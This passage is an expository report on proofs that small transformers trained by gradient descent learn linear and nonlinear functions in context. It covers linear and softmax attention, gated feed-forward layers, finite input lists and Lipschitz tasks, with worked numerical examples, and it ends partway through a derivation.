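# Theoretical guarantees for in-context learning of nonlinear functions by transformers trained with gradient descent

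## What does it mean to prove that a transformer learns functions in context?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to carry out a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model such as GPT-3 can continue with "dog". These models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation, attention, lets the output at one position in a sequence draw on the contents of other positions. Designers choose a transformer's architecture but don't program it with a procedure for learning from examples. Its weights are set by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them a little in the direction that reduces the prediction error. Since 2023, theorists have studied transformers small enough to analyse by hand and proved that, for some kinds of task, gradient descent leads from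 its starting point to weights that predict well on tasks absent from training.

### Functions in place of language

Translation is too loosely defined for a theorem, so *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) used functions instead, and most later proofs keep its formulation. It begins with a task distribution, which is a rule for drawing a function f at random, for instance by drawing random coefficients. Each prompt is made by drawing a new f, N inputs x_1 to x_N and one further input, the query x_query, and computing the labels y_i = f(x_i). The model receives the N pairs (x_i, y_i) and the query, and has to output f(x_query). Because f changes from prompt to prompt, the weights have to encode a way of estimating it from the examples rather than store a single function.

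The proofs usually write the prompt as a matrix with one column, or token, per example:

| x_1 | x_2 | … | x_N | x_query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | y_2 | … | y_N | 0 |

Each x is a vector of d numbers and each y is a single number, so the matrix has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns, where N is the context length. The zero is a placeholder for the missing answer.

Pretraining means choosing weights that make the squared error small on average over prompts. With θ for the weights and ŷ for the model's prediction, the population loss is

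L(θ) = ½ E[(ŷ − f(x_query))²],

where the expectation E runs over the function, the examples and the query. Real training replaces it with an average over some finite number B of prompts. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with a step size η. Many proofs study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

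*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) says that a model in-context learns a class of functions up to an error floor if, for any small ε, its expected error falls below the floor plus ε when test prompts are long enough. This error is averaged over functions as well as inputs, so the model may still predict a rare function poorly. The floor can also be above zero. For the one-layer linear model that the paper analyses, the floor shrinks only as the training prompts get longer, however many examples the test prompt holds.

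### The experiments that raised the question

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch, without using any text. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts at each, covering about 32 million functions. On random linear functions of 20-dimensional inputs, the model's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the optimal method for this problem, reaches zero error after 20. The model could not have achieved these results by memorising the training functions, because even the best match among the 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2.

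Transformers also learned nonlinear functions in context, with a separate model trained for each class. On decision trees of depth 4, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. XGBoost, a standard tree-fitting program, had an error of 0.62, which fell to 0.31 when it was given the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on. On random two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units, the transformer had an error of 0.17, the same as a network of that shape fitted to the examples in the prompt with a gradient method.

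When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on 50-dimensional linear functions, the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps. It came close to the optimum when they started with inputs confined to five dimensions and gradually added the rest, a schedule known as a curriculum. This bears directly on the theory because the architecture was the same both times, so good weights existed in both cases, but gradient descent found them within that budget only with the curriculum.

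### One layer of attention

Twelve layers are far too many for the training proofs, which cover a single, simplified attention layer. In its general form, such a layer has three weight matrices, for keys, queries and values. It multiplies each column of the prompt by the key matrix and the query's column by the query matrix, then measures how well each column matches the query by taking the inner product of the two results. The softmax function turns these inner products into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The layer then multiplies each column by the value matrix and outputs the weighted average of the results.

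Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, made three changes. They merged the key and query matrices, which enter the formula only through their product, and kept only the d × d block Q that compares inputs with inputs. They fixed the value matrix so that it passes the labels through unchanged. And they masked the query's own column, so that it takes no part in the average. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, still use the same three. What remains is

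ŷ = Σ_i attn_i · y_i, with attn_i = exp(x_i·Q x_query) / Σ_j exp(x_j·Q x_query).

Here attn_i is the attention score of example i. The scores are positive and sum to one, so the prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the prompt and lies between the smallest and largest labels. The matrix Q determines which inputs count as similar to the query. It contains all the trainable weights, of which there are 400 when d = 20.

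A small case shows what Q does. Let the inputs be points in the plane, and let the hidden function be f(x) = 1 + a + 2a², where a is the first coordinate of x. The prompt contains the examples (1, 0) with label 4, (0, 1) with label 1, and (−1, 0) with label 2. The query is (1, 0), so the correct answer is 4.

With Q = 0, every match is zero, so each example gets weight 1/3 and the prediction is the average label, 7/3 ≈ 2.33, for every query. If Q = 5I instead, where I is the identity matrix, the matches are 5, 0 and −5, their exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 0.007, and the weights are about 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005. The prediction is then 3.98. The calculation uses the labels but not the formula for f, so with another function's labels the layer would again return almost exactly the label of the example that coincides with the query.

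Without the mask, the query's column, which has a placeholder label of zero, would match the query as well as the first example does. It would take about half the weight, and the prediction would drop to 2.00.

A query that coincides with no example is harder. At (0.8, 0.6) the true value is 3.08.

| Key-query matrix | Prediction at (1, 0), true value 4 | Prediction at (0.8, 0.6), true value 3.08 |
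|---|---|---|
| Q = 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Q = 5I | 3.98 | 3.19 |
| Q = 50I | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A larger Q is always better for the exact match, but for the new point it helps only up to a certain size, after which the layer copies the nearest label and overshoots. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, describe this tradeoff in terms of the width of an attention window around the query. A wide window mixes in labels from distant points, where the function may have a different value, while a narrow window uses few examples and so averages out less of any noise in their labels.

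Statisticians have used this kind of estimate, called Nadaraya–Watson regression, since 1964. The match is exact when, for example, all inputs have length 1 and Q = cI. Then x_i·x_query = 1 − ½‖x_i − x_query‖², and the constant cancels in the softmax, so the weights are proportional to exp(−c‖x_i − x_query‖²/2), a Gaussian of width 1/√c centered on the query. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats attention as a learned kernel smoother. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that attention uses the labels to learn its measure of similarity, whereas the classical rule uses distance alone.

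Much of the theory concerns a simpler relative, linear attention, which drops the softmax:

ŷ = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i·Q x_query) · y_i.

These weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In the example above with the query (1, 0), setting Q = I gives weights of 1/3, 0 and −1/3 and a prediction of 0.67. Setting Q = 50I gives a prediction of 33.3, far above every label in the prompt. Collins and colleagues observe that rescaling Q in linear attention does not change the relative weights of the examples, so linear attention has no window to widen or narrow.

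Collins and colleagues merge the key and query matrices into a single matrix Q without loss of generality. They justify this by saying that they study the best weights, not the dynamics of reaching them. That argument does not apply to proofs about training, because gradient descent on Q follows a different path from gradient descent on two separate matrices whose product is Q, even if both can end in the same place. Most of these proofs merge the matrices anyway to keep the calculation tractable.

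### Existence, generalisation and training

Garg and colleagues note that their definition of in-context learning depends only on the model, regardless of how its weights were obtained. The definition therefore allows three quite different theorems, all of which people summarise as "transformers can learn this class in context".

An existence theorem shows that suitable weights exist, typically by constructing a transformer whose layers carry out a known algorithm step by step. The broadest of these theorems show that a large enough transformer can approximate any continuous map from prompts to predictions. Zhao calls this kind of universality "a possibility result, not a training guarantee". A generalisation theorem assumes that the weights with the lowest training loss have been found, by whatever means, and bounds their error on new tasks. A training theorem proves that, under gradient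 descent or gradient flow from stated initial weights, the loss falls to a stated level or the weights converge to a minimum.

Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, prove an existence theorem, a generalisation theorem and a training theorem for a problem in which each label comes from one of several hidden linear functions, chosen at random. Their existence theorem constructs a many-layer transformer, with up to four attention heads per layer, that runs a version of expectation-maximisation, the classical algorithm for such mixtures. Their generalisation theorem covers multi-layer transformers and bounds the excess error of the empirical risk minimiser by a term that falls as 1/√B with the number B of training prompts. Their training theorem covers a single layer of linear attention.

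That layer is much too small to run the algorithm from the existence theorem, so the training result does not show that gradient descent finds that algorithm. The training theorem also assumes that the hidden coefficient vectors average to zero. Jin and colleagues show that for long prompts, the trained layer approaches the linear predictor built from that average, and under their assumption this predictor outputs zero for every query. Gradient flow reaches the global minimum, but the predictor at that minimum is not very useful.

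Existence and generalisation together would give a training theorem if gradient descent were guaranteed to find the lowest point of the loss. It is guaranteed to do so when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and the steps are small enough. The loss of an attention layer is not convex, even when only Q is left to train, so gradient descent can stall at poor weights or move very slowly across a plateau. When Garg and colleagues trained without a curriculum, the loss stayed flat for an extended period and then dropped sharply. A training theorem has to rule out stalling along the whole path, and most of the effort in the proofs goes into this. The rest of this report covers training theorems for nonlinear functions.

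### What to ask of a training theorem

Two theorems can both conclude that "gradient descent learns the class" under very different assumptions, so the assumptions need as much attention as the conclusion. One important assumption is which weights gradient descent can change, because each frozen weight supplies part of the solution in advance. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) trains Q and freezes everything else. The layer therefore averages labels from the first step, as in the Q = 0 row of the table, and training only has to adjust how much weight each label gets.

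The initial weights can also carry information. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues start from Q = 0, where all examples count equally. Zhang and colleagues require two blocks of initial weights to have matched sizes below a certain bound, and they leave open whether other random starts work. Jin and colleagues go further and build the initial matrix from the covariance of the hidden coefficients, a fact about the task distribution that a model would ordinarily have to learn. Their experiments succeeded with plain random starts, which suggests that the condition is needed more for the proof than for training.

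Several proofs draw every input from a finite list of vectors v_1 to v_K and make the prompt long enough that each vector almost certainly appears in it. The copies of v_k have a combined attention score Attn_k, so the prediction is Σ_k Attn_k f(v_k). Every query then exactly matches an input in the prompt, as in the first column of predictions in the table. If the inputs vary continuously, the second column applies, and enlarging Q alone no longer works. A guarantee for a finite list may also fail for inputs outside that list. Deng and colleagues show that if the test inputs are all perpendicular to the training inputs, the trained layer does no better than random guessing. Training changed Q only along the directions of the training inputs, so all the match scores are zero and the prediction is again the plain average.

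Most of the proofs use the population loss, which amounts to assuming an unlimited supply of prompts. They therefore don't establish how many tasks pretraining needs, which in practice accounts for a large part of the resources it takes. For linear functions in 20 dimensions, Garg and colleagues found some in-context learning after training on 1,000 distinct functions. With about 10,000, the error was close to that of training with no limit on the number of functions.

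The last thing to check is the convergence rate. A convergence result for gradient flow may identify the limit without bounding the number of steps. For linear functions on a finite list, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps is polynomial in K and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. The worked example shows part of the reason for the dependence on ε. No finite Q makes the prediction exactly 4, so the weights have to keep growing, but the gradient shrinks as the error does. When the best weights are finite, convergence can be much faster. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a linear rate for one such problem, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

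## Why do the proofs for linear functions not cover nonlinear ones?

The training proofs for nonlinear functions build on two results from 2023 about linear functions, f(x) = w·x, where each prompt has its own random vector w. Zhang and colleagues analysed linear attention on Gaussian inputs, and Huang and colleagues analysed softmax attention on inputs from a finite list. In both settings, training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Neither proof carries over to nonlinear functions. Linear attention cannot produce a nonlinear function of the query, whatever its weights are. Softmax attention can, but the proof about its training relies on properties of linear tasks.

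### Linear attention on Gaussian inputs

Zhang and colleagues take inputs from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, and draw the entries of w as independent standard Gaussians. They train the value weights along with the key-query weights. Because of how they initialize these weights, the prediction depends throughout training on only two parts of them, the matrix Q and a number v that multiplies the whole linear attention sum.

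Because v multiplies Q, the loss is not convex. It also has a stalling point at v = 0, Q = 0, where both gradients vanish. The proof therefore starts from v = σ and Q = σS, where S is a positive semidefinite matrix whose squared entries sum to one, and it requires

σ² ‖Γ‖ √d < 2, with Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (1/N) tr(Λ) I.

Here ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ, and tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs. For 20 independent inputs of variance 1 and prompts with N = 40 examples, Γ is 1.525 times the identity, and σ must be below about 0.54.

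This initialization keeps the weights away from zero, where gradient flow would stall. At the start, v² equals the sum of the squared entries of Q, and gradient flow preserves this equality, so neither v nor Q can vanish while the other grows. The bound on σ makes the starting loss lower than the loss at zero weights. Since gradient flow never raises the loss, the weights cannot shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues then prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, by which the squared gradient norm is always at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. The excess loss therefore shrinks exponentially, and the product vQ converges to Γ⁻¹.

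For a test prompt with M examples, the trained layer predicts

ŷ = x_query · Γ⁻¹ ((1/M) Σ_i y_i x_i).

One step of gradient descent on the prompt's squared error, starting from a weight vector of zero, would give the average in brackets. The factor Γ⁻¹ corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. As the prompt gets longer, the average approaches Λw and Γ approaches Λ, so the prediction approaches w·x_query.

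The excess error has one part that falls as 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another that falls as 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts. With 20 inputs and training prompts of 40 examples, the trained layer divides every prediction by 1.525 even when the test prompt is unlimited, so its normalised squared error levels off at about 0.12. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had a far lower error after 40 examples, so this theorem describes a much cruder method than the one large models learn.

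### What happens when the labels are not linear

The formula for the trained layer applies to any labels, and Zhang and colleagues calculate its error when the test prompt comes from a nonlinear function. The expected error is that of the best linear predictor plus terms that vanish as M and N grow. They describe this as a form of robustness, which it is for noisy linear labels. But if the function is nonlinear, adding examples cannot bring the expected error below that of the best linear predictor.

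For example, if f(x) = x² and x is a single standard Gaussian number, the best predictor of the form βx is zero, because x and x² are uncorrelated. With long training prompts, the error formula becomes 3 + 15/M. The 3 is the mean of x⁴, which is the error from always answering zero. The 15 is the mean of x⁶, which enters through the random fluctuations of the average in brackets. With 15 examples, the error is 4, so the trained layer does worse than always answering zero. More examples lower the error toward 3 but never below it.

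Other weights would not do better. The prediction of a linear attention layer can be regrouped as

ŷ = β·x_query, with β = (v/N) Σ_i y_i Qᵀx_i.

The vector β depends on the examples, but once they are in place, the prediction is a linear function of the query. If the layer predicts p at x, it has to predict −p at −x. The correct answer at both points is t = x², so the two squared errors add up to

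(p − t)² + (−p − t)² = 2p² + 2t².

When x and −x are equally likely, the best choice is p = 0. Adding a row of ones to the prompt lets the layer also output a constant a, and the sum becomes 2(a − t)² + 2p². The best slope is still zero, and the best constant is the mean of x², which is 1, leaving an error of 2. A random coefficient, as in f(x) = c·x², doesn't help either, because labels and predictions scale together.

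Zhang and colleagues leave the query's column in the attention average, which could add a term cubic in the query. The weights that would produce this term start at zero and stay there under gradient flow.

Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, prove that stacking layers of linear attention does not help with nonlinear functions. For any fixed target function, a stack of masked linear attention layers of any depth has an expected error at least as large as that of the best linear predictor with a constant term. This holds even though the output of L layers is a polynomial of degree up to 3^L in the entries of the prompt, and the best weights for linear tasks leave most of each matrix at zero, so much of the capacity is unused.

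Their proof goes through the layers one at a time. The mask prevents the query from affecting the columns that hold the examples, so each layer multiplies the query's column by a matrix that depends only on the examples. If the column was linear in the query before the layer, it is still linear afterwards. The query therefore appears only to the first power in the polynomial, and all the higher powers are powers of the examples.

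### Nonlinear features from feed-forward layers

A standard transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers, which transform each column separately. Sun and colleagues study a simple gated feed-forward layer. It multiplies a column by two different matrices, multiplies the results entry by entry, and adds the product to the column. Each entry of the product is quadratic in x because it is the product of two linear functions of x. For a single input x, the layer can compute (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1 and store it beside 1 and x.

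If this layer comes before linear attention, the attention layer receives φ(x) = (1, x, x² − 1) in place of x. Any quadratic function of x is linear in φ(x), so the model can now predict labels x², which linear attention alone could not. For standard Gaussian inputs, the entries of φ(x) are uncorrelated, with mean squares 1, 1 and 2. In a long prompt with labels y_i = x_i², the average of y_i φ(x_i) approaches (1, 0, 2). Dividing each entry by its mean square gives (1, 0, 1), so the prediction is 1 + (x_query² − 1) = x_query². The attention layer is still linear in its query input, but that input now includes the squared term.

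Sun and colleagues prove that such a block exists for quadratic functions of d inputs, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/N. The block needs one row for every possible term, or (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 rows in total, which is 231 for 20 inputs. They also show that it is hard for a single block to work with fewer rows. Suppose the tasks are random combinations of m uncorrelated features of unit size, with independent coefficients of variance 1. If the feed-forward layer captures only m′ dimensions of the space these features span, the error is at least m − m′, regardless of the layer's design or the prompt's length.

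A deep network can avoid the limit on width by computing a few quadratic terms in each block instead of all of them at once. The block's attention layer then improves the prediction using only those terms. This is block-coordinate descent, an optimisation method that updates one group of coefficients at a time. Sun and colleagues construct a network of this kind with about 2d rows. A gated layer can also multiply features that an earlier layer produced, so two gated layers can produce terms of degree four, and longer stacks can reach any degree.

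They trained such networks on prompts of 200 examples from random quadratic functions of three or four inputs. A six-layer linear attention model did much worse than any of the networks with gated layers, and deeper gated networks did better than shallower ones. Four inputs give 15 quadratic terms, more than the networks' 12 rows could hold, but the deep networks learned the task anyway.

Another experiment used cubic functions with ten terms to test whether later layers build on earlier features. It compared a ten-layer network whose gated layers could use any row with a version whose gated layers could use only the original inputs, which limited it to quadratic terms. The unrestricted network had a clearly lower error, but the restricted one still improved with more examples because it could learn the quadratic part.

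These experiments show that training can find good weights, but the theorems don't explain how. For a single block, the paper analyses a two-stage procedure that optimises the gated layer with the attention weights frozen, then the attention weights with the gated layer frozen. The analysis assumes that each stage minimises the loss exactly. This is a substantial assumption for the gated layer because, with attention frozen, the prediction is a degree-four polynomial in that layer's weights, and the argument doesn't rule out poor local minima. For deep networks, the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist.

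Sun and colleagues point out that their inputs can be any Gaussian vectors, whereas earlier theory on attention with nonlinear feature maps restricted inputs to a fixed list. However, the earlier work includes guarantees about training with gradient descent, which Sun and colleagues do not provide.

### Softmax attention on a finite list

Softmax attention isn't limited to linear functions of the query, because the query appears inside an exponential. Huang and colleagues were the first to analyse how gradient descent trains it for in-context learning. Their analysis uses a list of orthonormal vectors v_1 to v_K, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

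The random vector w has mean zero and identity covariance, so the values f(v_1) to f(v_K) are uncorrelated with variance 1. For given attention scores, the expected squared error on the query v_k is therefore

E_k = (1 − Attn_k)² + Σ_{m≠k} Attn_m².

It is zero only if all the attention goes to copies of v_k. Huang and colleagues follow two kinds of quantity through training: A_k = v_k·Q v_k, which measures how strongly the query v_k matches copies of itself, and B_{k,n} = v_n·Q v_k, which measures how strongly it matches a different vector v_n. Differentiating the loss shows that one step of gradient descent raises A_k by the average over prompts of

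η · p_k · Attn_k · E_k,

where p_k is the probability of drawing v_k. Because the vectors are orthonormal, a step that improves the match for one query leaves the others alone.

Most of the iteration bound follows from this expression. In the balanced case, every p_k is about 1/K, and so is every attention score at the start. A_k then grows by about η/K² per step. It has to reach about log K before copies of v_k can hold a fixed share of the attention against K − 1 competitors, which takes at most on the order of K² log(K)/η steps. This is the first phase. In the second phase, Attn_k is no longer small, but E_k is shrinking towards the target error ε, and growth slows to about ηε/K per step. A_k still has to reach about log(K/√ε). The two phases add up to the bound that Huang and colleagues prove:

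T = O( K² log(K)/η + K log(K ε^(−1/2))/(εη) ).

For K = 100, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, ignoring hidden constants, the first phase takes about 46,000 steps and the second about 69,000. The theorem also requires the prompt length N to be at least some polynomial in K, and ε not to be extremely small relative to K. Even the best weights leave an error that is exponentially small in a polynomial of K, because a prompt occasionally contains no copy of the query.

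In the imbalanced case, one vector v_1 makes up a fixed share of all inputs, and each of the others has probability of about 1/K. p_1 and Attn_1 are therefore large from the start, and queries equal to v_1 reach error ε in a single phase of O(log(ε^(−1/2))/(εη)) steps, a bound that doesn't depend on K. The rare queries satisfy the same bound as in the balanced case, but they go through four phases. At first, a rare query v_k gives most of its attention to v_1 because v_1 fills much of the prompt. Gradient descent lowers B_{k,1} by about η/K per step, while A_k rises by only about η/K². Attention to v_1 therefore falls well before attention to v_k grows much. Growth of A_k becomes the main effect only when v_1's share of the attention has dropped to roughly 1/√K, after which the rare queries converge to the same accuracy as the common one.

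Every function on a list of orthonormal vectors is linear, because for any values f(v_1) to f(v_K), the vector w = Σ_k f(v_k) v_k reproduces them exactly. The trained layer has learned to look up the matching example, so it would return nearly the right value for any of these functions. The linearity assumption matters because it determines the distribution of tasks during training. When the values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the formula for E_k has no cross terms, and any attention on a wrong vector increases the error. If f(v_1) and f(v_2) were always equal, attending to v_2 instead of v_1 would not increase the error, so gradient descent would get no signal to tell them apart. If the vectors were not perpendicular, a step taken for one query would also change the matches of others. Li, Duan and Liang later extended the approach to Lipschitz functions.

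### Where the linear case stands now

Work since 2025 has relaxed several of these assumptions for linear tasks, including the unlimited supply of prompts. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, train linear attention on a fixed set of P prompts with the value matrix frozen. Freezing it makes the prediction linear in the remaining weights and the loss a convex quadratic, so they can solve gradient flow exactly. The solution splits into independent directions, each converging exponentially at a rate equal to an eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the training prompts.

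For D-dimensional inputs, the layer has D(D + 1) weights that matter, and P prompts can produce at most P nonzero eigenvalues. With 20-dimensional inputs and fewer than 420 prompts, the data never move the weights in some directions, though weight decay can still pull them towards zero. In a simplified version with D² weights, many eigenvalues lie close to zero when P is about D², so part of the solution converges very slowly.

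For softmax attention, the finite list of inputs is no longer necessary. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, use the fact that when the inputs are Gaussian and the prompt is very long, the softmax weights effectively move the centre of the input distribution from zero to ΛQx_query without changing its spread. The layer therefore outputs the average of f over a Gaussian centred at that point. If f(x) = w·x, deviations on opposite sides of the centre cancel and the output is w·ΛQx_query, exactly as with linear attention.

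Boursier and Boyer bound how much the output and its gradients differ between finite and infinite prompts, and show that training with finite prompts stays close to training with infinite ones for long enough to reach a similar loss. The convergence result of Zhang and colleagues then extends to softmax attention, including for inputs with unequal variances. The theorem guarantees an error within any ε of the optimum if prompts are long enough, but gives no explicit prompt length or number of steps. An earlier proof by Siyu Chen and colleagues from 2024 gives rates, but only for inputs with identity covariance. In Boursier and Boyer's experiments with five inputs, linear attention always had a lower error than softmax attention, though the gap narrowed as prompts grew. These results therefore show no advantage for softmax attention on linear tasks with Gaussian inputs.

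The same linearisation makes it possible to analyse several softmax layers trained together. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) precondition the gradient updates, rescaling them using the covariance of the data entering each layer. They prove that the excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that doesn't get worse with depth, down to a floor that shrinks roughly as 1/n with n training examples.

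However, this is ordinary regression on one fixed linear map, with no new task in each prompt, so it isn't a theorem about in-context learning. The guarantee also covers only Hera-PSD, a constrained variant of the algorithm, and assumes that the part of the map the layers must learn is symmetric and positive definite after rescaling by the input covariance. The unconstrained version, Hera, has no such guarantee, but it did best in a forecasting test on a chaotic system, with a test error of 0.041, compared with 0.273 for Hera-PSD and 2.22 for AdamW, a standard optimiser.

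Boursier and Boyer compare finite and infinite prompts for general tasks, as long as inputs and labels rarely take extreme values. An analysis of training in the infinite-prompt limit is missing for nonlinear functions, because with them the layer is no longer linear in that limit. For example, if f(x) = x², the input is standard Gaussian and Q is a single number q, the average of x² over the shifted Gaussian is 1 + q²x_query², which is not linear in x_query. The best value, q² = 2/3, gives an error of 2/3.

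| Model, with unlimited examples | Best prediction for f(x) = x² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0 | 3 |
| Linear attention with a row of ones | 1 | 2 |
| Softmax attention | 1 + (2/3)x² | 0.67 |
| Gated layer, then linear attention | x² | 0 |

Softmax attention can do better than any linear fit here, but gradient descent from Q = 0 would never reach such a solution. At Q = 0, a small change in Q alters the prediction by an amount that is odd in x_query, while the prediction error is even in x_query. For symmetric inputs, their product averages to zero, so the gradient vanishes and the weights do not change. The same happens for every function with f(x) = f(−x), at any prompt length. Starting from a small nonzero Q avoids this problem in the one-dimensional example, but a proof would have to show that it does so in general. Huang and colleagues can start from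 Q = 0 because orthonormal vectors never include both x and −x.

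## How does softmax attention learn Lipschitz functions on a finite set of inputs?

The lookup strategy that gradient descent finds for linear tasks would work just as well for nonlinear ones, but the linear proof doesn't explain why training on nonlinear tasks would lead to it. Li, Duan and Liang (2025) try to explain why it would. They keep the single softmax attention head, train only Q, start it from zero and run gradient descent on the population loss. Their class of tasks is unusually broad and can include polynomials and exponentials if the labels meet two conditions on their size.

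### The inputs and the tasks

All inputs come from a finite list, v_1 to v_K. In the linear proof of Huang and colleagues, these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so any two of them are √2 apart. In the setting of Li and colleagues, any two vectors are a distance of order Δ apart, where "of order" means up to a constant factor. Each vector has a probability p_k of order 1/K, so no input is much more common than the others.

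The tasks are non-degenerate L-Lipschitz functions. The Lipschitz condition limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The function f can therefore change by at most about LΔ between two vectors on the list. Non-degeneracy, as the proof uses it, adds a matching lower bound, so that |f(v_k) − f(v_n)| is of order LΔ for every pair of different vectors and their labels are always clearly apart.

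For example, suppose a function has the values 3, 2 and −2 on three perpendicular vectors of length 1. The largest gap between two values is 5 and the distance between any two vectors is Δ = √2, so L must be at least 5/√2 ≈ 3.5. With L = 5/√2, the smallest gap, 1, is a fifth of LΔ, which is acceptable if the constant factor is at least 5. A constant function satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every L but is degenerate. The function f(x) = ‖x‖² is also degenerate here, because it is constant on vectors of the same length.

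Non-degeneracy gives gradient descent a signal for distinguishing the vectors. In the linear proof, uncorrelated values provide this signal. Li and colleagues replace that assumption with a minimum gap, which doesn't require the values to be independent or to average to zero.

The Lipschitz condition is weaker than it sounds, because every function on a finite list of inputs is Lipschitz for a large enough L. The values of f between the listed vectors don't affect any prompt. L and Δ enter the theorems only as the product LΔ, the typical gap between labels. With exact matches and no noise, the narrowest attention window is always best, and L affects only how long training takes to reach it.

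### How evenly the prompt covers the list

The proof requires each vector v_k to appear in the prompt with frequency close to its probability p_k. With tolerance δ, v_k must appear between (p_k − δ)N and (p_k + δ)N times among the N examples.

For example, with K = 10 equally likely vectors and N = 1,000 examples, each vector appears 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A tolerance of δ = 0.03 allows between 70 and 130 copies of each vector, and in nearly all prompts, all ten counts fall within that range. With N = 100, the same tolerance allows between 7 and 13 copies, and in most prompts, at least one count falls outside that range.

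This is why the theorems require N to be at least of order K³. At N = K³, the share of examples equal to v_k typically deviates from 1/K by about 1/K², which is much smaller than 1/K. The theorems also require K to be at least of order 1/ε, where ε² is the target loss, so higher accuracy requires a longer list of inputs as well as a longer prompt. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the list needs 100 vectors and the prompt needs a million examples.

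### From the loss to the attention scores

Because the attention scores add up to one, the prediction error for the query v_k equals a weighted sum of gaps between labels:

ŷ − f(v_k) = Σ_{n≠k} Attn_n (f(v_n) − f(v_k)).

Only attention to the wrong vectors contributes. The total of that attention is 1 − Attn_k, and each gap in brackets is at most of order LΔ, so the error is at most of order (1 − Attn_k) LΔ. Squaring this and averaging over queries and prompts gives the first lemma of Li and colleagues, which expresses the loss as

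½ Σ_k E[ 1{x_query = v_k} (1 − Attn_k)² · O(L²Δ²) ].

The symbol 1{x_query = v_k} equals 1 when the query is v_k and 0 otherwise. In the three-vector example, with equal attention and the query v_1, the prediction is the average label, 1, and the correct answer is 3. The label of v_1 differs from the label of v_2 by 1 and from the label of v_3 by 5, and the error of 2 is a third of the sum of these differences.

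This lemma replaces the linear case's exact formula for the error E_k, which relies on uncorrelated values. The lemma gives only orders of magnitude, but it also reduces the problem to showing that Attn_k approaches 1 for every query v_k, which is enough to make the loss small for every function in the class.

### Why the matching score rises

As in the linear case, the proof tracks how strongly the query v_k matches its own copies, A_k, and a different vector v_n, B_{k,n}. Differentiating the loss shows how much one step of gradient descent pushes each of them. The formulas treat every match as a quantity that training adjusts separately, which is exact for orthonormal vectors:

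- A_k changes by η E[ 1{x_query = v_k} Attn_k (f(v_k) − ŷ)² ].
- B_{k,n} changes by η E[ 1{x_query = v_k} Attn_n (f(v_k) − ŷ)(f(v_n) − ŷ) ].

The change in A_k contains a square, so it is never negative. Giving more weight to the correct label moves the prediction toward that label, whatever the function is. The change in B_{k,n} can have either sign. If f(v_n) lies on the same side of the prediction as the correct label, attending more to v_n also helps, even though v_n is the wrong vector.

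The three-vector example shows both cases. The table lists the pushes for the query v_1 when all attention scores are 1/3, leaving out the step size and the probability of the query. The second function is the first with its values at v_2 and v_3 swapped.

| Values at v_1, v_2, v_3 | Push on the match with v_1 | Push on the match with v_2 | Push on the match with v_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −2 | +1.33 | +0.67 | −2.00 |
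| 3, −2, 2 | +1.33 | −2.00 | +0.67 |
| Average of the two | +1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

For the first function, v_2 has the label 2, which is closer to the correct answer than the current prediction of 1, so training on that prompt alone would strengthen the match with v_2. Training on the second function alone would weaken it. Only the match with v_1 gets stronger on both functions, and averaging over the two functions weakens the matches with the other two inputs.

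The pushes in each row always add up to zero, because the deviations f(v_n) − ŷ, weighted by the attention scores, cancel by the definition of ŷ. If the wrong vectors are all alike on average across tasks, each B_{k,n} therefore falls 1/(K − 1) times as fast as A_k rises. For linear tasks on orthonormal vectors, Deng and colleagues' formula for the trained layer gives exactly this ratio.

Li and colleagues reach a similar picture for their wider class, using orders of magnitude. Their second lemma replaces each difference between a label and the prediction with its typical size. The change in A_k becomes η times

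E[ 1{x_query = v_k} Attn_k (1 − Attn_k)² · Θ(L²Δ²) ],

where Θ stands for "of order". The size of the change in B_{k,n} becomes η times

E[ 1{x_query = v_k} Attn_n (1 − Attn_k)(1 − Attn_n) · Θ(L²Δ²) ].

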